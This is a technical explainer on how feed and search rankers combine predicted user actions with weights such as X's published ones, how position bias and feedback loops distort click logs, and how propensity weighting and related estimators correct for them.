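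The sum also depends on calibration. Reports have a weight of −100, so if the network predicted 0.002 for reports of post A instead of 0.001, A's score at the higher reply weight would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 and A would rank below the other post.

Engineers usually write this formula by hand. RecsysML + LLMs' *The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys* gives a typical example, a × p(click) + b × p(engagement) + c × p(return next day), and points out that ranking models learn to predict the terms but not to maximise the total. The essay says this arrangement is easy to audit and to test piece by piece, but recommends training the network to maximise the total directly. People would still have to choose a, b and c, because the proposed reward is the same kind of weighted sum, calculated from what users did instead of from predictions.

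Companies adjust the weights often. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter, now X, stored its formula separately from its code for this reason. Companies usually try out new weights with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares outcomes. Such a test might show that halving the reply weight reduces replies and increases time in the app. Whether that is an improvement depends on which outcome the company prioritises, so much of the judgement about what makes a good feed is made outside the supervised training.

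### The weights X has published

X first released the code of its current system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (heise) noted that the release showed that a block counts against a post and a reply counts in its favour, but not by how much. The description X published in May gave the formula, but again without the numbers.

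X added its working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, lists them:

| Action in a post's favour | Weight | Action against it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 | Block the author | −31.2 |
| Reply, quote, or send as a direct message | 5 each | "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Follow the author | 4 | Mute the author | −58.8 |
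| Share in the ordinary way | 2 | Report | −234 |
| Repost | 1 | | |
| Like | 0.5 | | |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | | |
| Open a link to another site | 0.2 | | |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 | | |

The weights multiply the probability that a given viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X added this correction the next day, after many readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term added. On a typical post, reports therefore lower the score by less than likes raise it, despite their much larger weight.

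A prediction with a small weight can also add more to a post's score than one with a large weight. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code, found a weight of 0.004 for each second the viewer is predicted to spend on a post. If the prediction enters the sum directly in seconds, an expected 10 seconds adds 0.04, while a 5% chance of a like, weighted at 0.5, adds 0.025. An action's influence on the order depends on its weight multiplied by how much its prediction varies from one post to another, so the weights alone don't show which actions matter most.

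The weights have since changed. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, follows each release of the code with the help of an AI model, and reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 around the end of November. The first two changes are increases of exactly 10%, which look more like adjustments made by hand than the output of a training procedure. Mick describes the penalty as having grown, and it did grow relative to the weight on replies between people who follow each other, which stayed at 20. It shrank relative to the weight on likes, which had risen to 0.708, so the ratio of "not interested" to likes fell from 86 to 1 in August to about 79 to 1.

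In October Elon Musk, who owns X, also announced changes to the predictions themselves. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, X would no longer rely primarily on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it, and that the effect on users' feeds was uncertain. A better prediction changes the order only if its weight is not zero, and according to Mick, the formula in late November gave a weight of 0 to its score for finishing a video.

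### Twitter's formula of 2023

Twitter had published an earlier formula in March 2023, for a system that used hundreds of inputs designed by engineers. Accounts of its weights differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) takes its figures from a description file in the release. Compared with a retweet, a like counted half as much, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author then responded to 75 times as much. The Knight essay notes that Twitter revised the file soon after the release, so a 2023 figure may depend on which version the writer used. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* adds a weight of about −369 for a report, but wrongly calls the file leaked.

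By Messing's figures, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. This drop does not establish that replies matter less to the feed now, because the two formulas include different actions and use probabilities from different networks.

Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula appeared to leave out predictions of how long users would pause on a tweet. In his view, ranking by such involuntary signals promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it. X's current formula includes predicted pause time, and the change Musk announced in October would give it more importance.

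### Adjustments after the sum

X changes the scores further before it builds the feed. JOPR describes five steps in the August code.

The first deals with posts that score below zero. With X's August weights, post A from the example would score −0.109 and post B 0.028. (The example's report probabilities are much higher than is typical on X.) The code moves all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps them in order but below every other post. Later steps penalise posts by multiplying their scores by fractions, which would otherwise raise a negative score by bringing it closer to zero.

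The second step can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The third limits repetition of an author. If k posts by the same author already rank higher, the multiplier is

m(k) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

so the author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. The fourth step multiplies posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. The last one selects posts that differ from one another, at some cost in score.

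Each of these numbers reflects a preference about what the feed should be like, and none comes from the log. According to its repository, X has removed hand-designed inputs from its ranking network, but people still decide how the network's output is used.

They can also vary the formula by relationship. For original posts by people who follow the viewer and are followed back, the August code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If posts A and B both came from such people, A would outscore B by 0.191 to 0.103 instead of ranking last. The bonus favours friends' posts that the viewer is likely to reply to, and does little for a friend's holiday photo that the viewer would enjoy without replying.

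### What a reply leaves out

In the log, a reply is a 1 whether it thanks the author, corrects a mistake or calls the author an idiot. The probability of a reply is therefore a total:

P(reply) = P(friendly reply) + P(hostile reply) + P(any other reply)

The formula gives two posts the same credit for a 2% chance of a reply, even if one would start a pleasant conversation and the other a fight. Watch time has the same problem, since people also finish videos that frighten them.

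A narrower label does not necessarily solve this. In 2023, Twitter gave a large bonus for replies that the author responded to, which can reward arguments because people who are arguing also respond to each other. Mick reports that X has started to label posts that solicit replies, and that, according to X's own description, predicted replies do not count towards such a post's rank. One of the switches for this is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that it was in use. The label also does not cover posts that make people furious without soliciting replies.

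### What negative actions can correct

The four negative actions are less ambiguous, and their weights are so large that they can outweigh a high predicted chance of a reply. If the network predicts that a viewer is unusually likely to mute an author, that author's posts can rank low for that viewer while still ranking high for others. The Knight essay recommends that users spend some time marking what they don't want, because negative feedback also had a high weight in the 2023 formula.

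Rare actions are hard to predict. Suppose that 5% of impressions lead to a like and that reports are a thousand times rarer. A million impressions then contain 50,000 likes and 50 reports. Chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, which is about 0.4% of the likes but 14% of the reports. A post with 10,000 impressions would average half a report, so the network has to predict reports on it mainly from how people reacted to similar posts. A large weight makes a rare action count for more, but it also multiplies the errors in the prediction by the same factor.

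The formula contains only predictions for individual viewers, so a mass-reporting campaign does not simply subtract points from a post. Antipov adds that X uses a negative action for ranking only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person who took that action, which excludes people who followed a link from a group chat to report it. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still have an effect through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

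Negative actions also depend on someone recognising a post as unwanted and bothering to press a button. A reader who finds a post unpleasant but scrolls on has a 0 for all four, just like a reader who was content with it. And a person who spends the evening watching one alarming health video after another is interested in them, so has no reason to press "not interested".

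## How does the earlier ranking system distort the logs?

The predictions in a value formula come from a network trained on how people reacted to an earlier version of the service. That version determined which items they saw and in what order, and it favoured items it predicted they would respond to. Whether and where an item appears affects how many clicks it gets, so a network trained on the log can attribute the effect of that placement to the item's appeal.

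### Items that nobody saw

The items missing from the log are those the logging policy scored low, not a random sample. This makes underestimates much harder to correct than overestimates. If a model overestimates a video, the service shows it, people swipe past it, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. But the service doesn't show a video that the model underestimates, so no reactions arrive that could raise the estimate.

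A field experiment on a short-video platform suggests how much demand a service can miss in this way. Luo, Yao and Zhang (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities recorded short videos urging people to go to bed. For randomly chosen users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

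Luo and colleagues explain that the ranking system had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities and had shown them too little celebrity content to correct the error. The campaign, which was meant to help people sleep, produced the missing reactions. Later updates used them, presumably making the predictions more accurate, and the feed went on showing related videos. The experiment randomised the boost but not the retraining, so new viewing habits could account for part of the lasting effect. But the feeds themselves also changed after the campaign, which fits their explanation.

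Search logs have similar gaps. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) describes someone who typed "NDLF" into a university library's search page to find a digital library foundation's website. The results contained only minutes of staff meetings, probably because the foundation's own page did not include the abbreviation. Clicks on those results could show which minutes people preferred, but not that the right page was missing.

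### Position and the examination model

Researchers usually describe position bias with the examination model, which is the earlier equation for exposure and relevance with position determining the exposure:

P(click) = P(looked at, given position) × P(click, given looked at)

The first factor depends only on where the item is, and the second only on how well it suits the user.

Suppose 10% of people who look at item A click on it, compared with 15% for item B. Everyone looks at position 1, but only 40% look at position 2. The old system shows both items on 10,000 pages and puts A first on 9,000 of them.

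| | A first | B first | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks on A | 9,000 × 0.10 = 900 | 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 40 | 940 (9.4%) |
| Clicks on B | 9,000 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 540 | 1,000 × 0.15 = 150 | 690 (6.9%) |

A model trained on these clicks without the positions would predict click rates of 9.4% for A and 6.9% for B, and would rank the worse item first. Yet B had a higher click rate than A in both positions, 15% against 10% at the top and 6% against 4% below. Its overall rate is lower because on 90% of the pages it was in the lower position, where most people did not look. A has the higher overall rate whenever the old system puts it first on more than about 73% of the pages, so a less lopsided split could also mislead the model. With an even split, B's overall rate would be 10.5% and A's would be 7%.

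Suppose the service adopts the naive model and always puts A first. In the next 10,000 pages, A gets 1,000 clicks (10%) and B gets 600 (6%). A's lead has grown from 2.5 percentage points to 4, so the mistake looks better supported, although users' behaviour hasn't changed. Collecting more pages like these would make the wrong answer look more certain. If the old system had favoured B, the same process would have entrenched B, the better item.

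The second log is also harder to correct. The first included 1,000 pages with B on top, so comparing the items within each position would have revealed the mistake. Once A is always first, a 6% click rate for B could equally mean that 40% of people look at position 2 and 15% of those click, that 60% look and 10% of those click, or that everyone looks and 6% click.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses this problem for a type of model common in industry, which adds a position score to an item score. If every item stays in one position, raising a position's score and lowering its items' scores by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged, so clicks cannot determine either score. Items that appear in more than one position remove this ambiguity if they link all the positions, for example if one item appears in positions 1 and 2, another in 2 and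 3, and so on. If the model scores items by their features, similar items in different positions can also provide the links, though close matches become rarer as the number of features grows.

### How researchers established position bias

Most of the classic evidence comes from eye-tracking experiments with search engines. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions with Google, and obtained usable eye recordings from 29 students. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Before clicking on the first result, they looked at the second in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the sixth in 4%.

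Google usually puts better results higher, so the students might have been choosing well. To test this, the researchers ran the experiment on new students and secretly altered the results page for some of them. One group saw the top two results swapped, and another saw the whole list in reverse order. Judges separately compared how relevant the descriptions of the results looked.

In the swapped group, the judges preferred the second result on 36 pages. The students clicked only the first result on 10 of these pages and only the second on 7. On the 28 pages where the judges preferred the first result, the students clicked only the first on 15 and only the second on 1. The students did respond to relevance, but they also favoured the top result. People look at the top two results about equally often, so attention does not easily explain this preference. The researchers attribute it to trust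 in Google's ordering and call it trust bias.

In the examination model, the chance that a user clicks a result after looking at it depends only on the item and the user. Trust bias is a problem for this model, and so is the influence of the other results on the page. When the list was reversed, students clicked on results that judges considered less relevant, with an average relevance rank of 3.27, compared with 2.67 in the other groups (1 is the best). A click may therefore mean only that the result looked better than the others on the page.

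The swapped and reversed groups had only five usable participants each, but related experiments had similar results. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues) found that college students strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that when the result people needed was moved further down the page, they searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a fact rather than a particular website.

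In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment of swapping Google's top two results or reversing the list, with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal position, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom. Position influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. This may be partly because many of them were studying library and information management. The students also rated the results' relevance themselves, after choosing, which could have made their choices look better.

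Researchers still treat position bias as a basic problem with clicks. A paper on correcting it, listed in the *Accepted Contributions* (2026) of RecSys, a leading conference on recommender systems, calls it "particularly pervasive".

The Cornell experiment also shows how easily a log can seem to confirm the ranking that produced it. One method of extracting preferences from clicks assumes that a clicked result is better than an unclicked result just below it. Joachims and colleagues calculated that if a user always clicked the first link without reading anything, the preferences extracted this way would agree with the judges 62.4% of the time, entirely because of Google's ordering.

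### Thumbnails, autoplay and layout

People usually decide whether to click before they have seen the item. In the Cornell data, when students clicked on a result after skipping others above it, the judges agreed 83% of the time that its description was better. When judges compared the web pages instead, they agreed 78% of the time. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but a gap would be expected if some descriptions make pages sound better than they are. A video's thumbnail can mislead people in the same way.

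Autoplay affects what the logs record as a response. If a feed starts a video automatically while the user is looking away, the log may record ten seconds of watch time. If the user had needed to click a thumbnail to start the same video, the log would have recorded none. A network without an input for whether a video autoplayed will overrate the videos that the old system tended to put in autoplay slots.

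Some industrial models therefore include the user's device, the type of content and the item's height on the screen, as well as its position. According to Hager and colleagues, each addition makes it harder to separate the effects, because similar items must appear in many combinations of position, device and size. If a service shows news only in large boxes and recipes only in small ones, you can't tell from the log how much of the difference in clicks is due to the boxes.

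### Popularity

Popular items have an advantage because the ranking model has more data about them. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, illustrate this with a simplified model of a streaming service that tries to recommend each person's favourite title. The service can fairly easily work out what kind of person likes a title that has thousands of plays. If its evidence about less popular titles is too weak, it recommends a hit instead. Some people who would have preferred something obscure then get the hit, and if they watch it, the service collects still more data about it.

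Ranking by past popularity can also create popularity. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's success varied widely between identical versions of the site. Its quality, measured by how it did in a control condition, predicted its success poorly. A ranking model trained on the log of a single version would have learned that version's hits, including songs that succeeded because of a lucky start.

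### When the old system chose the audience

Suppose a streaming service recommends the new season of a series to people who watched all the previous ones, and 30% of them watch it that evening. If 25% would have searched for it anyway, the recommendation added only 5 percentage points. But the log shows only the 30% figure, because the service recommended the season to all of these fans.

The logs are confounded because something that influenced the old system's choice also influenced the user's response. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses Netflix data, separates three reasons why people who are recommended a title watch it more than other people do. They were already more likely to watch it, a recommendation makes anyone somewhat more likely to watch, and it has a larger effect on the people the system selects. A record of recommendations and plays shows only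 the combined result.

Confounding can also make position bias harder to correct. If the new network receives all the information the old system used, it can in principle allow for how the old system chose items. This is difficult when, as with the cookery video, the old system relied on something the network does not receive, which might also be an unwritten business rule. The old system then puts some items at the top for good reasons that are not reflected in the network's inputs. These items get more clicks than their visible features would predict, and the network wrongly attributes the extra clicks to position. Correcting for position with missing information can therefore underrate items at the top, whereas ignoring position overrates them.

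Hager and colleagues tested this in simulations based on Bing search data, with a million visits and a known effect of position. When the new model could fully describe the simulated behaviour and the data contained enough overlap between positions, it recovered the true effect however good the old ranking was. When they gave the old ranking system 136 features and the new model only 100, the new model misjudged the effect of position, and the error grew as they made the old ranking less random. Reweighting the rows reduced the added error, but only if the old ranking contained some randomness.

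These results help explain the strange finding in earlier research that models of this kind performed worse when they learned from the logs of better ranking systems. Those experiments simulated a good system by sorting results according to experts' ratings. The ratings contained information that the new models did not receive, so Hager and colleagues argue that the experiments' design caused part of the problem.

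### Do feedback loops narrow what people see?

Services retrain their models often, so each model's rankings determine the data used to train the next. Researchers outside the companies can rarely observe this loop for long, so many simulate it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started with real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It then simulated two years of further choices, retraining eight kinds of recommender every month. The simulated users took some of their choices from a list of 20 recommendations and made the rest on their own. The share taken from the list, called the adoption rate, ranged from 0 to 100%.

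The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets equal use and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. In the Amazon simulation, full reliance on one of the recommenders raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. Under the same recommender, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86%. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. In the Last.fm results, concentration changed little, and the overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%. One simple recommender, which suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, slightly reduced the overlap and directed more listening to obscure artists.

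Each simulated user's choices also became less varied over the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but the decline was similar whatever the adoption rate. When choosing on their own, the simulated users drew 40% of their options from the items they had consumed most often and another 40% from generally popular items. These assumptions alone may explain much of the decline.

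In the largest live experiment in this group, better recommendation algorithms made viewing less concentrated. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, compared two groups among 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the algorithms, while the other received every improvement that Netflix released during the period. The improvements increased total viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but hardly affected the most obscure ones. The researchers attribute this to better algorithms needing less data to work out who would like a title, which helps moderately popular titles but not the most obscure ones, because those still have too little data.

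The Netflix experiment compared two personalised systems, so it cannot show what people would have watched without a feedback loop. It is still good evidence that newer models do not have to concentrate viewing further. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* also suggests that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. It estimates that, compared with Netflix's current system, ranking by popularity would reduce engagement by 12% and matrix factorisation, an older method of personalisation, would reduce it by 4%. Both would make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. These figures come from a statistical model of viewers' choices, not from live tests. They also describe what people watch, which can change even if their tastes do not.

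A feedback loop can also connect two ranking systems. In an ordinary A/B test, both systems usually train on the combined log, so each learns from what the other showed. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and reports finding it in a large live test on a global recommender system. In an example from *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), a new system shows more recently published items. The old system can then learn from users' reactions to these items without having taken the risk of showing unfamiliar content. If this improves the old system's recommendations, the test will understate the new system's advantage.

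### Three records from a news app

The discussion so far assumes that the log correctly records what people saw, but in practice even this can be uncertain. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app's records from January to June 2026. The audit distinguished between the topics people said they wanted, the articles the app recommended and the articles people opened. The records covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

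Users' stated interests partly predicted which topics they opened. For 77% of the 698 users with enough data, the topic they opened most often was one they had selected, compared with 62% when Park randomly matched users with one another's selections. But on average, only 23% of the topics in either a user's selections or their three most-opened topics were in both.

The link between recommendations and clicks was weaker still. Of the 11,440 clicks users made on days when they had a recommendation list, 11.29% were on an article in the list. Park estimated that this would have been 9.13% if each list had been chosen at random from all the articles the app recommended to anyone that day. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, and headline sections alone accounted for 65%.

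A low match does not show that the recommendations were bad, because the records contain the lists the app generated, not what appeared on people's screens. They also do not show whether a list came before a click on the same day. Treating these lists as impressions when training a ranking model would produce false labels. For example, an article that someone opened from the headlines could count as a success for the recommendation list.

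People's clicks also look less varied than their recommendations, partly because there were far fewer clicks, and a small sample usually covers fewer topics. The most common topic made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks, which doesn't by itself show that people refused the variety the app offered. When Park reduced each person's recommendations to the same number as their clicks, most of the gap in entropy, a standard measure of variety, disappeared. Among people with at least ten clicks, the gap was close to zero. A measure that gives more weight to the largest topics still showed a gap among the 251 users with the fullest records, so their reading was somewhat more concentrated than their recommendations.

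## How far can the distortion be corrected?

If a service knows how likely people were to look at each item, it can correct for position bias with inverse propensity weighting, which counts each click as 1 divided by that probability. Researchers call the probability the propensity, a term they also use for the probability that the logging policy showed an item at all. In the example of items A and B, everyone looked at position 1 but only 40% looked at position 2, so a click at position 2 counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 clicks.

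| | Clicks at position 1 | Clicks at position 2 | Weighted total | Share of 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40, counted as 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| B | 150 | 540, counted as 1,350 | 1,500 | 15% |

The raw totals of 940 and 690 put the worse item first. The weighted totals recover the true click rates among people who look.

### Why the weights work

Let r_i be 1 if the user in impression i would click on the item after looking at it, and 0 if not. Let e_i be 1 if the user looked. The log contains only the click, c_i = e_i × r_i. The weighted estimate of the click rate over n impressions is

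R = (1/n) Σ c_i / p_i

where p_i is the propensity, the probability that e_i = 1. The expected value of each term is

E[c_i / p_i] = r_i × E[e_i] / p_i = r_i × p_i / p_i = r_i

so the estimate is right on average, which statisticians call unbiased. The proof needs correct propensities, and none of them can be zero, because no weight can make up for clicks that could never occur. It also assumes that, at a given position, the people who look are no more likely to want the item than those who don't.

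To train a network this way, engineers can replace the label 1 for a click with 1/p. The error signal for a click on B at position 2 is then the prediction minus 2.5. About 6% of B's impressions there have the label 2.5 and the rest have 0, so the network learns to predict the average, 0.15.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel developed the method for search results in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). Their loss adds up the ranks of the relevant results, so it is low when those results are near the top. The weighted version includes only clicked results, so nobody has to decide what a missing click means.

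Accidental clicks do little harm if they are equally likely at every position. Suppose people who look at a result click with probability a if it is relevant and b if it is not, where a is larger. The expected weighted clicks are then b + (a − b) × P(relevant), which puts results in the same order as relevance itself. But the order can be wrong if b depends on position. The trust bias in the eye-tracking experiments may make b higher at the top, where people who trust the search engine click on some poor results just because of their position. Dividing by the chance of looking does not remove those extra clicks.

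*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel et al., 2016) applied the same weights to film ratings, where the propensity is the probability that a user rates a film. People seldom rate films they would dislike, so mistakes about those films hardly appear in the data. One simulation compared two sets of predictions that were perfect except that the first predicted five stars for some true one-star ratings, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of true four-star ratings. The first set's true average error was about four times the second's, but an unweighted average over the observed ratings made it look about one-sixteenth of the second's. Weighting recovered both true errors almost exactly.

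### The cost in variance

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one sample. Suppose that 15% of the people who look at an item click on it, but only 1% look. Each click has a weight of 100. Out of 10,000 impressions about 15 lead to a click, and each of these adds a whole percentage point to the estimated rate. A typical chance variation of four clicks therefore moves the estimate by four points, compared with about 0.4 if everyone had looked. The variance of one weighted click is

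r/p − r²

where r is now the click rate among people who look. To get the same precision as with full attention, the service would need about 117 times as many impressions.

The variance is much worse for whole lists. There are about 9 billion ways to choose and order 5 items out of 100, so a policy that picked among them at random would show each list with a propensity of about one in 9 billion. *Probabilistic Rank and Reward* (Aouali, Ait Sidi Hammou and colleagues, 2022) names three common remedies for this variance.

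The first is clipping, which treats every propensity below a threshold τ as if it were τ:

c_i / max(τ, p_i)

With τ = 0.1, the weight in the example falls from 100 to 10 and the typical error from chance falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate now centres on 1.5% instead of 15%. Clipping works better when only a few impressions have very small propensities. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, models trained on few clicks did worse with exact weights than with no correction, and clipping helped. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted model approached one trained on complete, noise-free labels, while the uncorrected model hardly improved.

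Self-normalisation divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases. Let o_i be 1 if the log contains the response y_i, for example a star rating:

R = Σ (o_i y_i / p_i) / Σ (o_i / p_i)

If every user would give every film four stars, ordinary weighting might still produce an average of 3.7 or 4.4, depending on how many ratings with large weights the sample happened to contain. Self-normalisation gives exactly 4, because it divides the weighted sum of the ratings by the sum of the same weights. In general, it introduces a small bias and often reduces the variance.

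Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction ŷ_i for every case and uses the weighted responses only to correct it:

R = (1/n) Σ [ŷ_i + (o_i / p_i)(y_i − ŷ_i)]

If the true propensity is π_i and the estimate of it is p_i, the expected error of one term is

(1 − π_i/p_i) × (ŷ_i − y_i)

When propensity weighting is used to correct a model's prediction, the expected error is the prediction's error multiplied by (1 − π/p), where π is the true propensity and p is the estimate. This product is zero if either the propensity or the prediction is right. Suppose the true rate is 15%, the model predicts 10%, and the propensity estimate is too high, so that π/p = 0.8. Weighting alone gives 12%, and the combination gives 14%. If the propensity estimate is instead a third of the true value, the combination gives 25%, which is further from the truth than the prediction was.

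The last two formulas require o_i for every case. A log usually records whether the service showed an item or the user rated it, but not whether the user looked at a search result they didn't click, so correcting for position bias requires modified versions of these formulas.

### Where the propensities come from

The most direct way to measure attention is to move the same item around at random. If an item gets clicks on 10% of pages when it is at the top and on 4% when a random swap puts it in position 2, people look at position 2 about 0.4 times as often as at position 1. This ratio is enough to correct the clicks, because multiplying every propensity (the chance that people look at a position) by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for a week on a search engine for scientific articles, exchanging the top result with one from a random place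 among the first 21. The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12. They needed swaps only to measure the propensities, so most users were unaffected.

Services can sometimes find swaps that have already happened, for example when two ranking systems in an A/B test placed the same result in different positions. This approach, known as intervention harvesting, gives wrong answers if the result was placed higher when it suited people better.

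Swapping items within a page reveals nothing about items the old system left out. To learn about those, the service has to show some items at random. Suppose it fills one slot at random on 1% of requests, from 500 candidates. An item the ranking model never picks then has a propensity of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, so a click on it has a weight of 1/0.00002 = 50,000. The engineers at least know this propensity exactly, and they can also use the random slots alone as a small, fair sample. Kang and colleagues point out that showing random items inevitably makes users less satisfied, so such data is hard to obtain.

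Click models avoid experiments by assuming how clicks come about. The examination model is one. Another, the cascade model, assumes that people read from the top, click on the first relevant result and leave. To fit the examination model, a procedure called expectation-maximisation begins with guesses for the propensity p and the click rate r. If the guesses for B at position 2 are 0.4 and 0.15, the chance that a user who didn't click had nevertheless looked is

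p(1 − r) / (1 − pr) = 0.34/0.94 = 36%

and the chance that the user would have clicked after looking is r(1 − p) / (1 − pr), or about 10%. The procedure uses these probabilities as labels, fits p and r again, and repeats. The dual learning algorithm, a related method, alternates between two weighted problems. It uses current propensities to estimate relevance and current relevance to estimate propensities.

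None of these corrections guarantees a correct answer. A click model can fit the log very well and still give biased estimates for a new ranking system, according to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026).

### Adding a position term

Many companies build the correction into the network with a two-tower model, which adds a score θ for the position k to a relevance score γ for the item:

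P(click) = σ(θ_k + γ)

Training fits the sum to the clicks, and the live service ranks by γ alone. Hager and colleagues mention versions of this method at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex.

Adding scores before the sigmoid is not quite the same as multiplying by a propensity. When A moves from position 1 to position 2, its click rate falls from 10% to 4%, which lowers its score by 0.98. B's click rate falls from 15% to 6%, which lowers its score by 1.02, so one value of θ₂ fits both fairly well. But if 60% of people click an item after looking at it, the same move would cut its click rate to 24% and lower its score by 1.56. If people behave as the examination model assumes, a two-tower model is therefore nearly right for rarely clicked items but clearly wrong for very attractive ones.

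A more basic failure occurs if the service always puts A first and B second. Two sets of scores then fit the resulting click rates of 10% and 6% equally well (θ₁ is 0 in both):

| θ₂ | γ for A | γ for B | Predicted clicks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.02 | −2.20 | −1.73 | 10% and 6% | B is better, but only 40% look at it |
| 0 | −2.20 | −2.75 | 10% and 6% | B is worse, and everyone looks at it |

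The two explanations give the same training loss, so a better training procedure couldn't decide between them, and neither could a billion more pages shown in the same order. Inverse propensity weighting solves the problem only if the 0.4 comes from a source other than these logs, because dividing B's clicks by 0.4 makes B the winner, while dividing them by 1 makes A the winner.

A model is identified when only one set of values fits the data. Similar items in different positions can take the place of swapping items between positions, and Hager and colleagues work out how similar they must be. Suppose the relevance score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two items' features. If two positions contain items a distance d apart, the errors in the positions' θ values that leave the fit unchanged can differ by at most 2Ld. This bound is small when the items match closely,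 but a very flexible network has a large L, which weakens the constraint.

In simulations, models that learned relevance from features recovered the true effect of position from a completely fixed ranking. A model with a separate score for each pair of query and result failed to do so unless the ranking included some random swaps. These conditions were ideal because the simulated behaviour followed the formula the models assumed.

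These results leave engineers with a dilemma, because the extra features that help a model describe users' behaviour also make close matches rarer.

### Why a good logging policy can mislead

Even when the model is identified, it can overestimate the effect of position if the old system used information missing from the model to put good items at the top. Training adjusts each position's θ until the prediction errors at that position average zero, so θ₁ rises when the top items get more clicks than the rest of the model predicts.

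The distortion can occur even when the old system ranks badly. It was just as strong when Hager and colleagues reversed a good simulated ranking, putting the worst results first. The distortion comes from uneven placement combined with errors in the new model.

The researchers' remedy divides each row's loss by the probability that the old system put that item in that position. This weighting makes the data resemble a log in which every item appeared equally often in every position, whereas ordinary position weights correct for how often people look at each position. A smaller error remained even with completely random rankings, because the model still could not describe the behaviour properly. The researchers therefore advise fixing the model first and checking whether its prediction errors vary with how the old system placed items.

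### Early successes

Both 2016 papers tested their methods on real people as well as in simulations. Schnabel and colleagues used two datasets in which people had rated some items they chose themselves and others that researchers picked at random. They trained on the ratings of the chosen items and tested on the ratings of the random ones.

| Dataset | People in training data | Squared error without weights | With weights |
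|---|---|---|---|
| Songs on Yahoo | 15,400 | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats in an imitation shop | 290 | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The error fell by 48% for songs and 9% for coats. The song experiment used 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities, while the coat experiment used none. The unweighted song model did not receive those ratings, so some of the large gain for songs may come from the extra information.

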